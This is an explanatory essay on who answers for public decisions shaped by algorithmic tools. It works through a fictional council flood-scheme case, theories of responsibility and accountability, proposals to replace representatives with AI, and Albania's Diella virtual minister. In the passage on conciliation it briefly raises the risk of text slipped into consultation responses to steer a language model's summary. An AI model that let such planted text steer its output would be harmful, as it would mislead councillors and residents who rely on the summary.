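# Responsibility for Decisions Informed by Algorithmic Tools in Democratic Government

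## Representatives, algorithmic tools and what being responsible means

In a democracy, voters choose representatives, who answer to voters, courts and auditors for what they decide. Here, a representative is an elected decision-maker, such as a councillor or member of parliament, or a minister who answers to an elected parliament. Many representatives now work with algorithmic tools, which are software that scores, forecasts, sorts, summarises or drafts for someone making a public decision. Examples include a flood model and a language model, a program that produces text and can condense thousands of letters into a page. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) describes AI as already helping governments to allocate resources and increasingly informing the decisions of courts and bureaucracies. When software has shaped a public decision,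 it can be hard to tell who has to explain the decision and who can fairly be blamed if it turns out badly.

### The flood-scheme case

In a fictional example, a town council of 23 members has £10 million, enough for one flood scheme. It can build at Riverside, which has 200 homes and most of the town's shops, or at Mill End, which has 500 cheaper homes. The council licenses a damage-forecasting tool from a private supplier, which retrains it every year on new insurance claims. According to the tool's forecast, a scheme at Riverside would prevent £30 million of damage over fifty years and one at Mill End £22 million. The council has also held a consultation (a formal invitation to comment on a proposal before it decides), and a language model will sort and summarise the 8,000 responses. A flood engineer on the council's staff runs the forecasting tool and briefs the councillors.

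The forecasting tool can inform, recommend or decide. It informs if the engineer gives the councillors both forecasts and they debate them alongside everything else they know about the town. It recommends if its output is a single proposal, "Riverside", which the councillors accept or refuse. It decides if the council has adopted a rule that the money goes to whichever site scores higher, so that the output takes effect without a further human choice. The three roles differ in how much human choice stands between the output and the building work, though the software and the arithmetic may be identical.

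Informing and recommending are hard to separate in practice. Two figures in the same unit are enough to rank the sites, and a busy councillor may well read £30 million against £22 million as advice. The unit is also a value choice, meaning a setting inside a tool that favours some interests over others. Measuring in pounds puts Riverside ahead, while counting homes puts Mill End ahead by 500 to 200.

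### Five senses of "responsible"

Suppose the council votes 14 to 9 for Riverside. A year later an election replaces several councillors, and the following winter the river floods Mill End and ruins 300 homes. An inquiry finds that many Mill End households had no insurance, so the claims data contained little evidence of earlier floods there, and the forecast for Mill End was far too low. Who is responsible?

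The word "responsibility" has several meanings. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart listed four of them in 1968 (role, cause, capacity and liability). Santoni de Sio and Mecacci revised the list for AI in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) to separate blame from the duty to explain. Five senses matter most for a council.

| Sense | Meaning | In the flood case |
|---|---|---|
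| Having caused it | One's act or omission contributed to the outcome | The supplier, the engineer and the councillors who voted for Riverside, among others |
| Having the job | The task belongs to one's office | The engineer for the forecast, the councillors for the choice |
| Owing an explanation (answerability) | One must explain and justify the decision to those entitled to ask | The council's present leaders, including any who joined after the vote |
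| Being open to blame | One did wrong and has no good excuse | Depends on what each person knew or should have known |
| Being legally liable | A court can impose a penalty or order compensation | Perhaps the council as a body, perhaps the supplier, perhaps nobody |

Different people can be responsible in these different senses. A councillor elected after the vote caused none of the harm, but if she now chairs the flood committee, she owes Mill End an explanation. The engineer contributed to the harm by passing on a false figure, but is blameless if no competent engineer would have spotted the gap in the data. A court might order the council to pay compensation even if no individual did wrong. When residents ask a leader to justify the decision, replying that "the model got it wrong" only identifies a cause.

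### The chain from voters to software

Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, describes representative government as a chain of delegation. Voters delegate to representatives, who in parliamentary systems delegate most of their authority to ministers, who delegate to civil servants. Accountability runs back up the chain, with civil servants answering to ministers and ministers to parliament. In the town, the chain is shorter, running from voters to councillors to the engineer, and the forecasting tool adds a link at the bottom. The engineer can delegate work to the tool but cannot hold it to account, because software has no duty to explain its output and cannot be penalised.

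The chain may be longer if the tool uses another company's rainfall model, and that model relies on something else. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns of an "accountability vacuum" in such long chains. It proposes that at certain points an AI agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human for new authority, and that there be a permanent record of who delegated what to whom. Liability requires someone who can pay, so the council's supplier would have to accept it in the contract.

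Bovens defines accountability fairly exactly. An actor has to explain and justify their conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The three stages are information, debate and judgement, and later scholarship usually keeps a similar division, according to *An Interactionist View of Accountability*. A forum can be a parliament, a court, an auditor or an electorate. Bovens considers the possibility of consequences essential, because without it the actor is merely volunteering information, but the forum need not impose them itself. For example, an auditor who exposes waste usually leaves it to parliament to act.

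This narrow definition of accountability excludes two things that councils often offer instead, transparency and consultation. Publishing the tool's code and data helps a forum but does not create one. Consultation lets residents give their views before the decision, but it does not require the council to justify itself afterwards or expose it to any consequence. The 8,000 responses may make the choice of site better informed and more legitimate, but they do not make anyone accountable for it.

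Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, applies the three stages to AI already in public use. American courts use statistical tools to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Rost rates accountability for these tools as strained because trade-secret claims block information and no structured forum makes the developer or the jurisdiction justify an error, although several jurisdictions have restricted or dropped such tools after criticism. Rost rates accountability under federal regulation of AI medical devices as strong because it has pre-market review, public advisory committees and the power to order recalls. These are one analyst's ratings, but they suggest that the weakness can lie in the institutions, since the sentencing tools are simple enough for outsiders to audit.

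### Many hands

A forum can have all the powers it needs and still not know whom to call to account. Dennis Thompson's *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) calls this the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is difficult to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. The flood decision involved the supplier's data scientists, the official who signed the licence, the engineer, the committee that drafted the motion and the 14 councillors who voted for it.

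Forums can take short cuts by holding the organisation liable as a body, letting the person at the top take all the blame, or treating every member as equally guilty. Thompson argues that hierarchical and collective answers distort the idea of responsibility, and prefers to judge each person individually. Someone is responsible for an outcome if their act or omission was a cause of it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion.

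Twelve votes would have carried the motion and 14 councillors supported it, so each of them can truthfully say that it would have passed without their vote. Thompson (2017) replies in *Designing Responsibility* that if this excuse clears one person, it clears them all, and then nobody is responsible. An act therefore counts as a cause if it would have been necessary had the other acts not been enough to produce the same result. All 14 councillors pass this test, because if two of them had voted the other way, the count would have been 12 to 11 and each remaining vote for Riverside would have been decisive.

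Ignorance excuses people only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. On Thompson's account, a forum need only show that mistakes of that kind were probable, not that an official should have foreseen the exact one. No councillor could have guessed that insurance claims were missing, but it was much easier to foresee that a forecast can go wrong where records are thin, and somebody should probably have asked about that. The tool's ranking of Riverside first did not compel the councillors, who remained free to vote for Mill End. Describing the outcome narrowly also helps to assign responsibility. Particular people are responsible for not asking what the forecast was based on, though nobody on the council is responsible for all the damage at Mill End.

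Responsibility also comes in degrees, and people keep it when they change posts. Dobel (1988), in *Personal Responsibility and Public Integrity*, a review of a later book by Thompson, highlights the book's judgement that people who fought a policy bear less responsibility than those who pushed it, and that people with more knowledge bear more. In Thompson's example, Abe Beame, mayor of New York during a fiscal crisis, deserved little blame for the measures he took as mayor but a good deal for the accounting practices that had led to the crisis, because he had earlier been the city's controller and budget director. A councillor who chose the forecasting tool years ago, as chair of the finance committee, would be in a similar position.

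Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, concedes that the method has a limit. After a disaster, the harm may exceed all the blame that a forum can fairly assign to individuals. Thompson proposes appointing named overseers to watch for defects in how the organisation works, so that next time it will be clear who failed. The council could give one official the duty of checking the tool's data each year.

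### The responsibility gap

All of this assumes that somebody could have known better or acted otherwise. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines undermine this assumption. People are responsible only for what they control, and control requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose. The operating manual for an ordinary machine describes what it will do, so operators have control and are responsible for its normal use, while the manufacturer is responsible if the machine departs from the specification. A machine that keeps learning in use has no fixed behaviour for a manual to describe. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost to the business. The manufacturer could not have predicted it. Matthias concluded that because society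 will not give up such machines, it faces a responsibility gap, in which harm occurs but no person can fairly be held responsible for it.

The argument fits the flood case only in part. Matthias was writing about machines that act by themselves, either too fast for supervision or where no expert is available, such as a cancer-diagnosis system for rural areas without a senior pathologist. A council has months to decide, an engineer to consult and a vote to take. Its tool resembles Matthias's examples only if the tool makes the decision. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that the gap Matthias described concerns only blame, and that bureaucracies produced such gaps long before machines could learn. They distinguish it from a gap in public accountability, which arises when discretion passes from officials to programmers and data analysts, often at private companies that are not politically accountable.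 This second gap seems the more immediate danger for the town, because the supplier decided what data the forecast would use.

One reply to Matthias is that people who choose to use an unpredictable tool answer for that choice. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) makes this reply by comparing the choice of AI for a task to appointing an agent or using a machine, either of which can fail. The councillors could not foresee a false figure for Mill End, but they could foresee that a learning tool would sometimes be wrong, and they based a £10 million decision on it. Matthias partly accepts this point in footnotes, allowing that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without a proper warning, but adding that there may have been no safe alternative.

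The reply is weaker when councillors had less choice or foresight. The council did not choose the tool if central government required it, and councillors could not weigh the risk of a known defect if the supplier hid it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* also warns that holding people responsible because they can foresee and control risks may become increasingly unworkable as systems grow more autonomous. Even where the reply holds, a careless choice of software may be a small fault compared with the harm of 300 ruined homes.

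*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) divides philosophers into fatalists, who think nothing can close the gap, and deflationists, who think existing institutions can cope, with constructive proposals in between. Deflationists point out that bridges sometimes collapse through nobody's fault, and that society accepts this if everyone took reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that what counts as reasonable care with AI is the very thing in dispute. This debate matters less for elected representatives than one might expect, because answerability does not depend on blame. The councillors can owe Mill End a full explanation, and lose their seats over it, even if none of them was at fault.

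### A tool compared with an adviser

A tool that informs or recommends does some of the work of an adviser. Thompson (2004), in *The Responsibility of Advisers*, thinks the common view of advisers excuses them too readily. On that view, they bear no responsibility for what officials do with their advice unless they deceived the official or did wrong in some way that the official could not have allowed for. Its defenders appeal to causation, intention or the adviser's role. None of these is adequate as the only test, though each may contribute to a full account.

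If advisers do carry some responsibility, replacing one with a tool removes someone who could bear it. The engineer can come before a committee, explain why she trusted the forecast, and lose her post. Councillors can put the same question to a language model, but its fluent reply may not describe how it produced the earlier output. They can cancel the supplier's licence, but the loss falls on the supplier rather than the software. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) points out that accountability also affects conduct beforehand, because people act more steadily when they know that consequences may reach them, whereas with an autonomous AI system the response happens around the system.

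*Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), a paper on language models that lonely people use as confidants, describes an advisory relationship with no responsible subject, where developers, providers and users can each point to the system's complexity. A council, a supplier and an engineer can deflect responsibility in the same way. Whatever responsibility a human adviser would have carried has to pass to people around the tool, and the obvious candidate is the official who presents its output to the councillors.

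### Six conditions to test

This reference proposes six conditions, listed below, under which representatives can rely on such a tool and remain responsible for what they decide. The list is provisional and does not come from any statute or theorist. Any of the conditions may prove too weak or too demanding when councils, ministries and parliaments try to meet it. Rost's framework also has six items, including legitimacy, non-domination and the power of outsiders to correct or stop a system, but it assesses whole regimes of oversight, while the conditions here apply to a single decision and the people who make it.

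1. Legal authority. The law gives the representatives the power to make the decision and permits the role they have given the tool. A rule that sends £10 million to the higher score might fail here even if every forecast were right.
2. Control of value choices. The councillors themselves settle whether the tool should count pounds or homes, and they know that they are settling it.
3. Real judgement. They weigh the output against other reasons and could reject it in practice as well as on paper. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can defeat this condition while the vote goes ahead as usual.
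4. Disclosure. People whom the decision affects can find out that a tool played a part, what role it had and who supplied it.
5. Stated reasons. The council publishes a decision record, an account of what it decided, who decided it, on what advice and why. "Riverside scored higher" only reports an output. A reason would explain why preventing more pounds of damage should count for more than protecting more homes.
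6. A forum with power to sanction. Some body can question the representatives afterwards, judge their answers and impose consequences, or prompt another body to do so. Elections alone may not be enough: in the flood case the town voted a year after the decision, before the river had shown anyone that the forecast was wrong.

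## Should a tool advise elected decision-makers or take their place?

All six conditions assume that elected people make the decision, but some philosophers and technologists doubt that they should. If software can forecast floods better than 23 councillors, has no personal ties to Riverside's shopkeepers and can take account of every household's wishes, perhaps the council's vote only adds error and self-interest.

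Some proposals for replacing representatives would let software hold an ordinary elected seat. Others would give every citizen a personal program that votes on their behalf, and still others would hand government to one system that works out what is best for everyone.

### The case for replacement

Politicians get tired, vote on subjects they know little about, deceive themselves and sometimes take bribes, whereas software does not tire, is hard to bribe and can search far more information than any politician could read. Lechterman's *The Perfect Politician* describes two early attempts to act on this contrast. In 2018 a chatbot named Alisa ran against Vladimir Putin for the Russian presidency, and developers in New Zealand built another, SAM, with similar hopes. Such candidates have mostly answered voters' questions about their positions, and none has won office. The flood case still shows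 the attraction, because a councillor who owns a shop at Riverside has a private reason to favour that site and the forecasting tool does not, though its supplier might.

Henrik Skaug Sætra defends a technocracy in which AI formulates policy in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence* (2020). Politics involves complex problems, masses of data and a balance between short-term and long-term effects, and AI already outperforms people on some problems of that kind. Sætra assumes that AI will learn to formulate policy well and asks whether political theory would still rule it out. He considers objections about people's nature as political beings, the need for participation, the absence of morality in machines, transparency and accountability. He concludes that none of them defeats the idea, so long as people control society's direction and fundamental goals and can fall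 back on other arrangements if the system fails.

Elected assemblies exist partly because millions of people cannot meet and vote on every law. The physicist César Hidalgo thinks technology has removed that obstacle. According to Lechterman, Hidalgo proposed in a 2018 talk that each citizen train a personal bot by answering surveys and sharing data. The bots would then negotiate with one another to draft and approve legislation, reducing or ending the role of politicians. Laws would draw on everyone's views instead of those of officials elected by a majority, and on much more than one vote every few years.

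AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an extract from the book *Rewiring Democracy*, develops a similar idea. It argues that an election conveys very little information, because a voter picks one candidate and the winner has to guess what else the voter wants. An AI proxy could vote for a citizen when their past choices made their view clear, and otherwise ask them. Ballots could offer many options instead of yes or no, and could be held far more often. In the most radical version, millions of proxies would debate and vote in a single legislature. People who are always outnumbered in their own district would gain a voice, and so might poorer people, who vote less. Proxies could also represent children, animals and future generations. The extract calls much of this speculative, but the town might gain from it. For example, a Mill End household's proxy could report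 that the family would accept a scheme at Riverside if the council repaired the drains on their street, which councillors may never have heard.

*Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2025) reviews experiments with large language models from the year or so after GPT-4 appeared in 2023. One team used survey data from Brazil's 2022 election to train models to predict individuals' political preferences, so that the models could stand in for them in collective decisions. Another team had a model write new statements based on what participants had said, and 84% of participants said that their assigned statement captured their view on abortion policy "excellently" or "exceptionally".

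Lechterman argues that if AI could overcome its biases and its vulnerability to hacking, and then governed better than elected people, anyone who values democracy only for its results would have to regard handing power to it as a moral obligation.

### What people say they want

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, reports that 36.6% of people agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. The figure comes from the ninth round of its Global Dialogues, an online survey of 1,103 people in 69 countries. The organisation paraphrases the question and does not say how many people answered it. It recruited participants through Prolific, a website for finding research volunteers. Of the participants, 67% were under 35, and they were also unusually urban and comfortable online. The figure is therefore not an estimate for the world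 or for any one country.

The share seems fairly steady, as an earlier round gave 38%, according to the organisation's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*. However, the wording has varied. *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, which reports answers from three rounds between March and August 2025, compares AI with "government representatives", which some people may take to include unelected officials.

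Few participants in the ninth round wanted AI to make decisions for them. When the survey asked how they would most like their community to make decisions, 3.7% chose an AI deciding for them, while 49.7% chose an AI that helps them understand the issues and leaves the decision to them. Even when asked to assume that AI decides more accurately than people, 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. People can consistently believe that a machine would choose better and still want to make the choice themselves. Only 8.4% wanted another human to decide for them, so the answers don't show much support for leaving decisions to councillors either.

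Other surveys have found more support for replacement. Lechterman cites one from 2021 in which 51% of Europeans and over 75% of Chinese respondents backed replacing at least some politicians with AI, compared with 40% of Americans and 31% of Britons. Replacing "some" politicians is a milder proposal than replacing all, and respondents may have backed it mainly to express annoyance with their current politicians.

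### The case against replacement

Representatives do much of their work outside the voting chamber, including negotiating with colleagues, managing staff, sitting on committees and meeting people who have problems. Lechterman thought it inconceivable that a chatbot could do all this without human supervision, but allowed that a more advanced AI agent might do it better than most people. AI agents can now carry out long tasks, so this objection is already somewhat weaker. It also doesn't apply to Hidalgo's proposal, which would abolish the job of representative.

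Lazar and Manuali's objection is more fundamental because they start from what democracy is for. They name six values, and consider the first three valuable in themselves and the others valuable for their effects. The last column of the table applies these values to the flood case, assuming that the money automatically goes to the site with the higher forecast.

| Value | What it means | What the town would lose |
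|---|---|---|
| Equality | Citizens have an equal right to contribute to the control of political power | The supplier's staff would influence the choice more than any voter |
| Authorisation | Voters empower those who act for them and hold them to account | Nobody whom voters elected would have picked the site |
| Participation | Taking part in politics is a good in itself | Residents would have no councillor to persuade |
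| Conciliation | Losers have clear reasons to accept defeat, and rivals look for compromises | Mill End would lose to a calculation that few residents can follow |
| Transformation | People change their views by engaging with opponents | The two neighbourhoods would not need to hear each other out |
| Collective intelligence | Decisions draw on what many people know | Facts missing from the insurance data might never come up |

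Conciliation matters most to their argument. A majority vote gives losers a reason to accept the result because everyone can see how it works. Mill End's residents can count 14 hands against 9. If a language model had instead read the 8,000 responses and named a site, residents could not have inspected how it got from the responses to its answer, and running it again might have produced a different one. Nor could they have been sure that nobody had slipped in text designed to steer it. Lazar and Manuali conclude that a procedure for settling conflicts of interest must be fair, simple, secure, transparent and contestable, and that language models cannot meet this standard now and arguably never will. The forecasting tool does a little better because the rule that the higher figure wins is simple enough, but the way the tool produces each figure remains a problem.

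They extend the point to personal proxies, arguing that some rule must combine the proxies' judgements. This seems too quick, because a plain count of the proxies' votes would be as transparent as a count of raised hands. The obscurity would lie inside each proxy, and a citizen could check her own but not her neighbour's. Accountability seems a worse problem. If several million proxies approve a bad law, every citizen has contributed to it and there is nobody to vote out. This would be Thompson's problem of many hands on a national scale.

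Proxies would also have trouble with bargaining and persuasion. The experiments that Lazar and Manuali describe predicted people's views from what they had already said, which treats those views as fixed, but councillors can change their minds or make deals. A shopkeeper who hears that many Mill End families have no insurance might decide that their homes should come first, and Mill End's councillors might accept Riverside in return for next year's drainage budget. Software could perhaps find that bargain, and designers could let people update their proxies as they go. But the shopkeeper would not have met the families, and Lazar and Manuali think that meeting one's opponents is valuable in itself.

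Condorcet's jury theorem gives one reason to care whether proxies resemble one another. Suppose one of two answers is correct and each voter independently has a better than even chance of choosing it. The majority is then more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. If each of the 23 councillors is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If all 23 make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 60% of the time. Lazar and Manuali doubt that AI proxies would think as differently from one another as the people they represent do. A country whose proxies all ran on two or three companies' models might lose much of the benefit of having many voters, and so might a council in which everyone defers to the same forecast. The theorem applies only to questions with a correct answer, such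 as which site will flood more often, and not to whether homes should count for more than pounds.

Some would infer what people want from their behavior instead of relying on proxies' guesses. Lechterman discusses the writer Jamie Susskind's idea of a "data democracy", which would measure preferences through travel, purchases and online activity. The results could inform politicians or even replace voting. The data would be plentiful and constantly updated, but people's browsing may reveal more about their vices than their values. It may also miss what matters to them. For example, a resident who never looks at the council's website may care a great deal about the river.

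These objections mostly concern flaws in how the software would work, so Lechterman imagines an "algocrat" without them. It reads everything that exists in digital form, allows for the biases in it and governs by its own judgement of justice and the common good. If it outperforms every elected government, democracy can no longer be justified by its results. Another popular defence is that democracy expresses people's equal standing, since giving some people more power implies that they are wiser or worthier. Lechterman doubts that this defence works against a machine, which is not a member of society and would enjoy no privileges in it. But this overlooks the people who would have to maintain the algocrat and be able to correct it, which would give them a power that other citizens lack.

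A defence based on self-government is stronger. Citizens under an algocrat could not see the laws as their own work, however good the laws were, and might reasonably feel like strangers in their own country. Lechterman admits that it is unclear how much this should matter, and that many people might accept it in exchange for a large reduction in injustice.

John Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) concerns systems that limit people's chances to take part in public decisions and to understand them. Danaher adapts an argument against rule by experts. Even if some people do know better, others can reasonably refuse to accept their authority, so good results alone do not make a procedure legitimate. Danaher expects that neither resisting such systems nor trying to accommodate them will succeed without sacrificing other things that people value.

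Sætra would answer that people can take part by choosing the goals. That works only if goals can be cleanly separated from methods, which is not the case in the town. All 23 councillors could agree to "reduce flood damage" and still disagree about whether to measure it in pounds or homes, and that choice determines where the money goes. Whoever settles such details is governing, so on Sætra's own terms people would have to keep control of many of them.

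### Central banks, formulas and the terms of delegation

Elected bodies already delegate important decisions. A 1998 act of parliament gave the Bank of England control of interest rates, which affect most households in Britain. After the 1920 census, the US Congress could not agree on how to redistribute House seats among the states, and kept the old distribution for the rest of the decade. A 1929 law made redistribution automatic, and since 1941 a fixed formula has set each state's number of seats from census figures. If these arrangements are democratic, it cannot be wrong in principle to let something other than an elected person decide.

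These arrangements are acceptable because of their terms. The British government sets the Bank's inflation target, currently 2%, and the Bank's committee chooses the interest rate to meet it. The committee publishes its votes, and the governor must write an open letter to explain any miss of more than one percentage point. Members of parliament can question the committee in public. The government can take the power back temporarily in an emergency, and parliament can repeal the act. The American formula needs less supervision because anyone with the census figures and a spreadsheet can repeat the calculation. *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* observes that people already leave most important decisions to institutions they barely understand, but expect to be able to vote out the officials accountable for an institution, or put pressure on it, when it does harm. Without that power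 over a tool, the comparison with existing institutions would not support letting the tool replace elected decision-makers.

A tool could meet similar terms for some jobs. The council might let software open and close sluice gates during storms, using water levels that councillors have set in advance. The engineer could check its performance after each storm, and the council could switch it off. An official would have to answer to the committee in the governor's place, since the software cannot. Legal limits on delegating power may still prevent even this arrangement.

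Choosing between Riverside and Mill End differs from setting interest rates. Nobody will know for years whether the forecast was right, so review comes late. Revoking the tool's power would not recover the £10 million, whereas the Bank can change an interest rate at its next meeting. The councillors would also have to specify in the mandate whether pounds or homes matter more, and by then they would have made most of the decision themselves. Because the supplier retrains the tool every year, adopting it would commit the council to versions nobody has seen, unlike a formula, which stays the same after a legislature adopts it.

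### Whether better tools weaken the case against

Several of the objections are temporary. Lazar and Manuali surveyed the literature in mid-2024 and doubted whether the models of that time could predict a voter's judgements or summarise long documents reliably. They expected that some of these limits could be overcome. Better software may also draw out local knowledge by asking residents good questions. The objection about opacity is harder to judge. An engineer can make a model's output repeatable by fixing its settings, but Mill End's residents still could not follow the reasoning, and a more capable system may be harder for anyone to check.

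The objections about authorisation, equality and self-government apply however good the software is, but acting on them does more harm as the software improves. If a tool would save 50 homes that the councillors' choice would lose, 50 families lose their homes because the councillors kept the right to choose, and it is not obvious that those families should be content with having had a vote.

Leaving decisions to elected councillors loses less of a good tool's benefit than it may seem, because they can use its advice without having to obey it. In an invented example, councillors receive 100 recommendations, follow 80 and reject 20. Replacing the councillors with the tool would change only those 20 decisions. If rejecting the advice made matters worse in 12 cases and better in 8, replacement would bring a net improvement of four decisions, but the town would give up its vote in all 100. Publishing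 the recommendations also makes corruption harder, since a bribed councillor who rejects one must explain in public why it was wrong. This argument does not cover decisions too fast or too numerous for a council to consider. For a choice like the flood scheme, though, anyone who favours replacement has to show that representatives would often reject good advice and that nothing short of removing them would help.

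### Diella, Albania's virtual minister

Albania has come closest to putting software in a minister's place, at least in name. In January 2025 its National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) launched a chatbot called Diella. It used technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Pérez's *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción termina envuelta* (2026). On 11 September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that Diella would become minister for public procurement. The law firm Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025) describes the job as assessing every bid for a public contract independently, so that tenders would be "100% free of corruption". Rama presented Diella as a way to prevent bribery, and the newspaper Tirana Times reported the claim that it would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism.

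Albania's president, Bajram Begaj, appointed Rama prime minister by a decree whose third article made Rama directly responsible for Diella. Analysts cited in Value the Markets' *Albania's prime minister appoints an AI-generated 'minister' to tackle corruption* interpreted this as giving Rama authority "for the creation and functioning" of the system. When journalists asked whether this violated the constitution, Begaj did not call Diella's role a ministerial post. Gazment Bardhi, the opposition Democrats' leader in parliament, called Diella's ministerial status unconstitutional. The constitution requires ministers to be eligible to sit in parliament, and a chatbot does not appear to be. When Rama presented Diella to parliament, opposition members shouted and banged on their desks until the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes.

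The decree at least gave parliament a person to question. In the terms of the flood case, Rama has the job and owes the explanation. But a prime minister cannot personally check every tender, and the decree did not establish who would. Almost a year later, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported that the government had promised auditable decisions but had not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders.

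There is little sign that Diella has overseen any. The IT expert Besmir Semanaj told the German broadcaster DW that there was no public evidence that Diella had become an autonomous decision-maker. In an undated government announcement, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, the economy minister aims to bring AI into public procurement by the autumn of the following year, which implies that it was not yet in use there. Jakes, in the New York Times article *Diella's creators accused of corruption, Rama refuses to talk about Balluku's arrest*, cites a December 2025 assessment by experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations, who credited the AI ministry with making tender decisions more efficient and impartial, but this is hard to reconcile with the minister's timetable. Some of Diella's visible work has been ceremonial. At an August 2026 event described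 in Dervishi (2026), *Çfarë mendon Diella për kolegët?*, Rama asked the avatar what it thought of the education minister, and it praised her as a colleague with valuable experience.

On 16 December 2025 Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors announced a case against the leadership of AKSHI, the agency that built Diella, and its director and deputy director were placed under house arrest. The investigation was real, unlike the stories about Diella from Russian sources that Tirana Times reported had circulated some weeks earlier. According to IntelliNews, which describes an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of journalists, prosecutors accuse senior officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. They also suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped and threatened with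 death to make him drop appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. Prosecutors have charged the director, the deputy director and two company owners, and the authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. As of August 2026 none of the accused had been indicted. The contract to develop Diella was not among the tenders under investigation.

The allegations therefore do not show that anyone tampered with Diella, but they do expose a gap in the argument from bribery, which covers the software but not the people who run it. Jakes asks whether someone could program an AI minister to ignore evidence of corruption. An agency whose leaders took bribes would be well placed to do that, and outsiders might find it harder to detect than a corrupt minister, whose bank account prosecutors can examine. The actor Anila Bisha has also sued the government, saying it used her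 face and voice for the avatar without permission, which the government denies.

By late 2026 Rama's government was describing a more modest role for the tool. On 17 November it presented a new system of centralised procurement, and its Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* reported that technology would support every step but people would still make the decisions. In the terms of the flood case, the tool would inform or recommend. Yet Gazeta Shqip's *Pas Diellës vjen Gjoni* reported that in the same speech Rama announced a second avatar, Gjoni, and looked forward to a time when the two would have much more control over the process. Losing bidders would then be able to check the records one by one. That would answer part of Lazar and Manuali's objection if the records explain why a bid lost and the bidder can take them to someone with the power to reverse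 the award.

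## Checking who holds the power to decide and whether it can be handed over

A losing bidder in Albania who wants to overturn an award must first find out whose decision it was, and Mill End's residents would have to do the same. A council that plans to use a tool should therefore start with the law that grants the power to decide. That law usually names an office, such as "the Secretary of State", or a body, such as "the council". The council can then ask whether the tool's role would move the power to a person or system that the law does not name.

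Judges worked out much of the law on who holds a power to decide, and whether they can hand it over, in cases about ministers and their officials before government used computers. Newer statutes deal with automation directly, but mostly with automated decisions about individuals.

### Ministers and the officials who act for them

English law starts from the rule that anyone given a discretion by Parliament must exercise it personally, unless Parliament has allowed them to pass it on. Ministers could not work under that rule, because no minister could attend to everything personally. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the owners of a factory requisitioned during the Second World War challenged the order because an official had made it and the minister had never considered it. The Court of Appeal upheld the order. Lord Greene explained that "responsible officials of the department"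 normally exercise a minister's powers, in a passage quoted in Landmark Chambers' *The Gerry Adams judgment*. In law the official's decision is the minister's own, and FTB Chambers' *Government Powers* (2020) cites a later case confirming that the minister is responsible for it. Lord Greene added that a minister who gave important work to someone too junior to do it competently would have to answer to Parliament for that choice.

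Illingworth argues in *Medieval institutions* that the Carltona doctrine cannot accommodate decisions that algorithms make or assist. The High Court held in *Forsey, R (on the application of) v The Northern Derbyshire Magistrates' Court* that the official must be "suitably qualified", a phrase that describes a person. A minister who let a program take the official's place might reply that choosing bad software is like choosing an official who is too junior, and that Parliament can punish either mistake. This reply has some force, because Carltona never required the minister to consider each case, only to answer for it. But to accept it, a court would have to treat a program as a civil servant. Parliament has provided a more direct route in the Social Security Act 1998, which allows a computer to make benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for operating it.

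Parliament can also require a minister to act in person, as the House of Lords noted in *Regina v Secretary of State for the Home Department ex parte Oladehinde*. A mistake about who must decide can come to light decades later. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court quashed convictions of Gerry Adams, the former Sinn Féin leader, because a junior minister had authorised his detention in the 1970s but the law required the Secretary of State to do so personally. Administrative Law Matters' *Escape from Carltona?* (2020) predicts that the ruling will have few wider consequences.

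An Australian case from 2023, *Davis*, involved work closer to what software does. The immigration minister had a personal power to replace a tribunal's decision with one more favorable to the applicant. As Administrative Law Matters recounts, junior officials screened the requests, and the two in dispute never reached the minister. The High Court of Australia ruled that the officials had exceeded their authority because they were in effect judging the public interest, which only the minister could do. A tool that ranks or filters requests could take over a minister's power in the same way, by determining which requests the minister sees.

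Councillors cannot rely on Carltona. If the town were in England, the Local Government Act 1972 would let the council arrange for a committee, a sub-committee, an officer or another council to carry out its functions, but the Act does not list software.

### Surrendering a discretion without transferring it

A decision-maker can also hand over a power without formally assigning it to anyone. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), a company wanted to dig gravel from farmland. The housing minister refused permission because his policy was to refuse unless the minister of agriculture dropped his objection. The High Court quashed the refusal because the housing minister had let a colleague with no power over planning decide the case. He was free to take agricultural advice and give it great weight, but he had to make the decision himself.

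Lawyers say that a decision-maker who follows a rule without considering exceptions has "fettered" their discretion. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971), the government refused investment grants for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The House of Lords accepted the policy because officials had remained willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. The flood councillors could therefore adopt a policy of normally funding whichever scheme prevents more damage, as long as they were willing to listen to Mill End's reasons for an exception.

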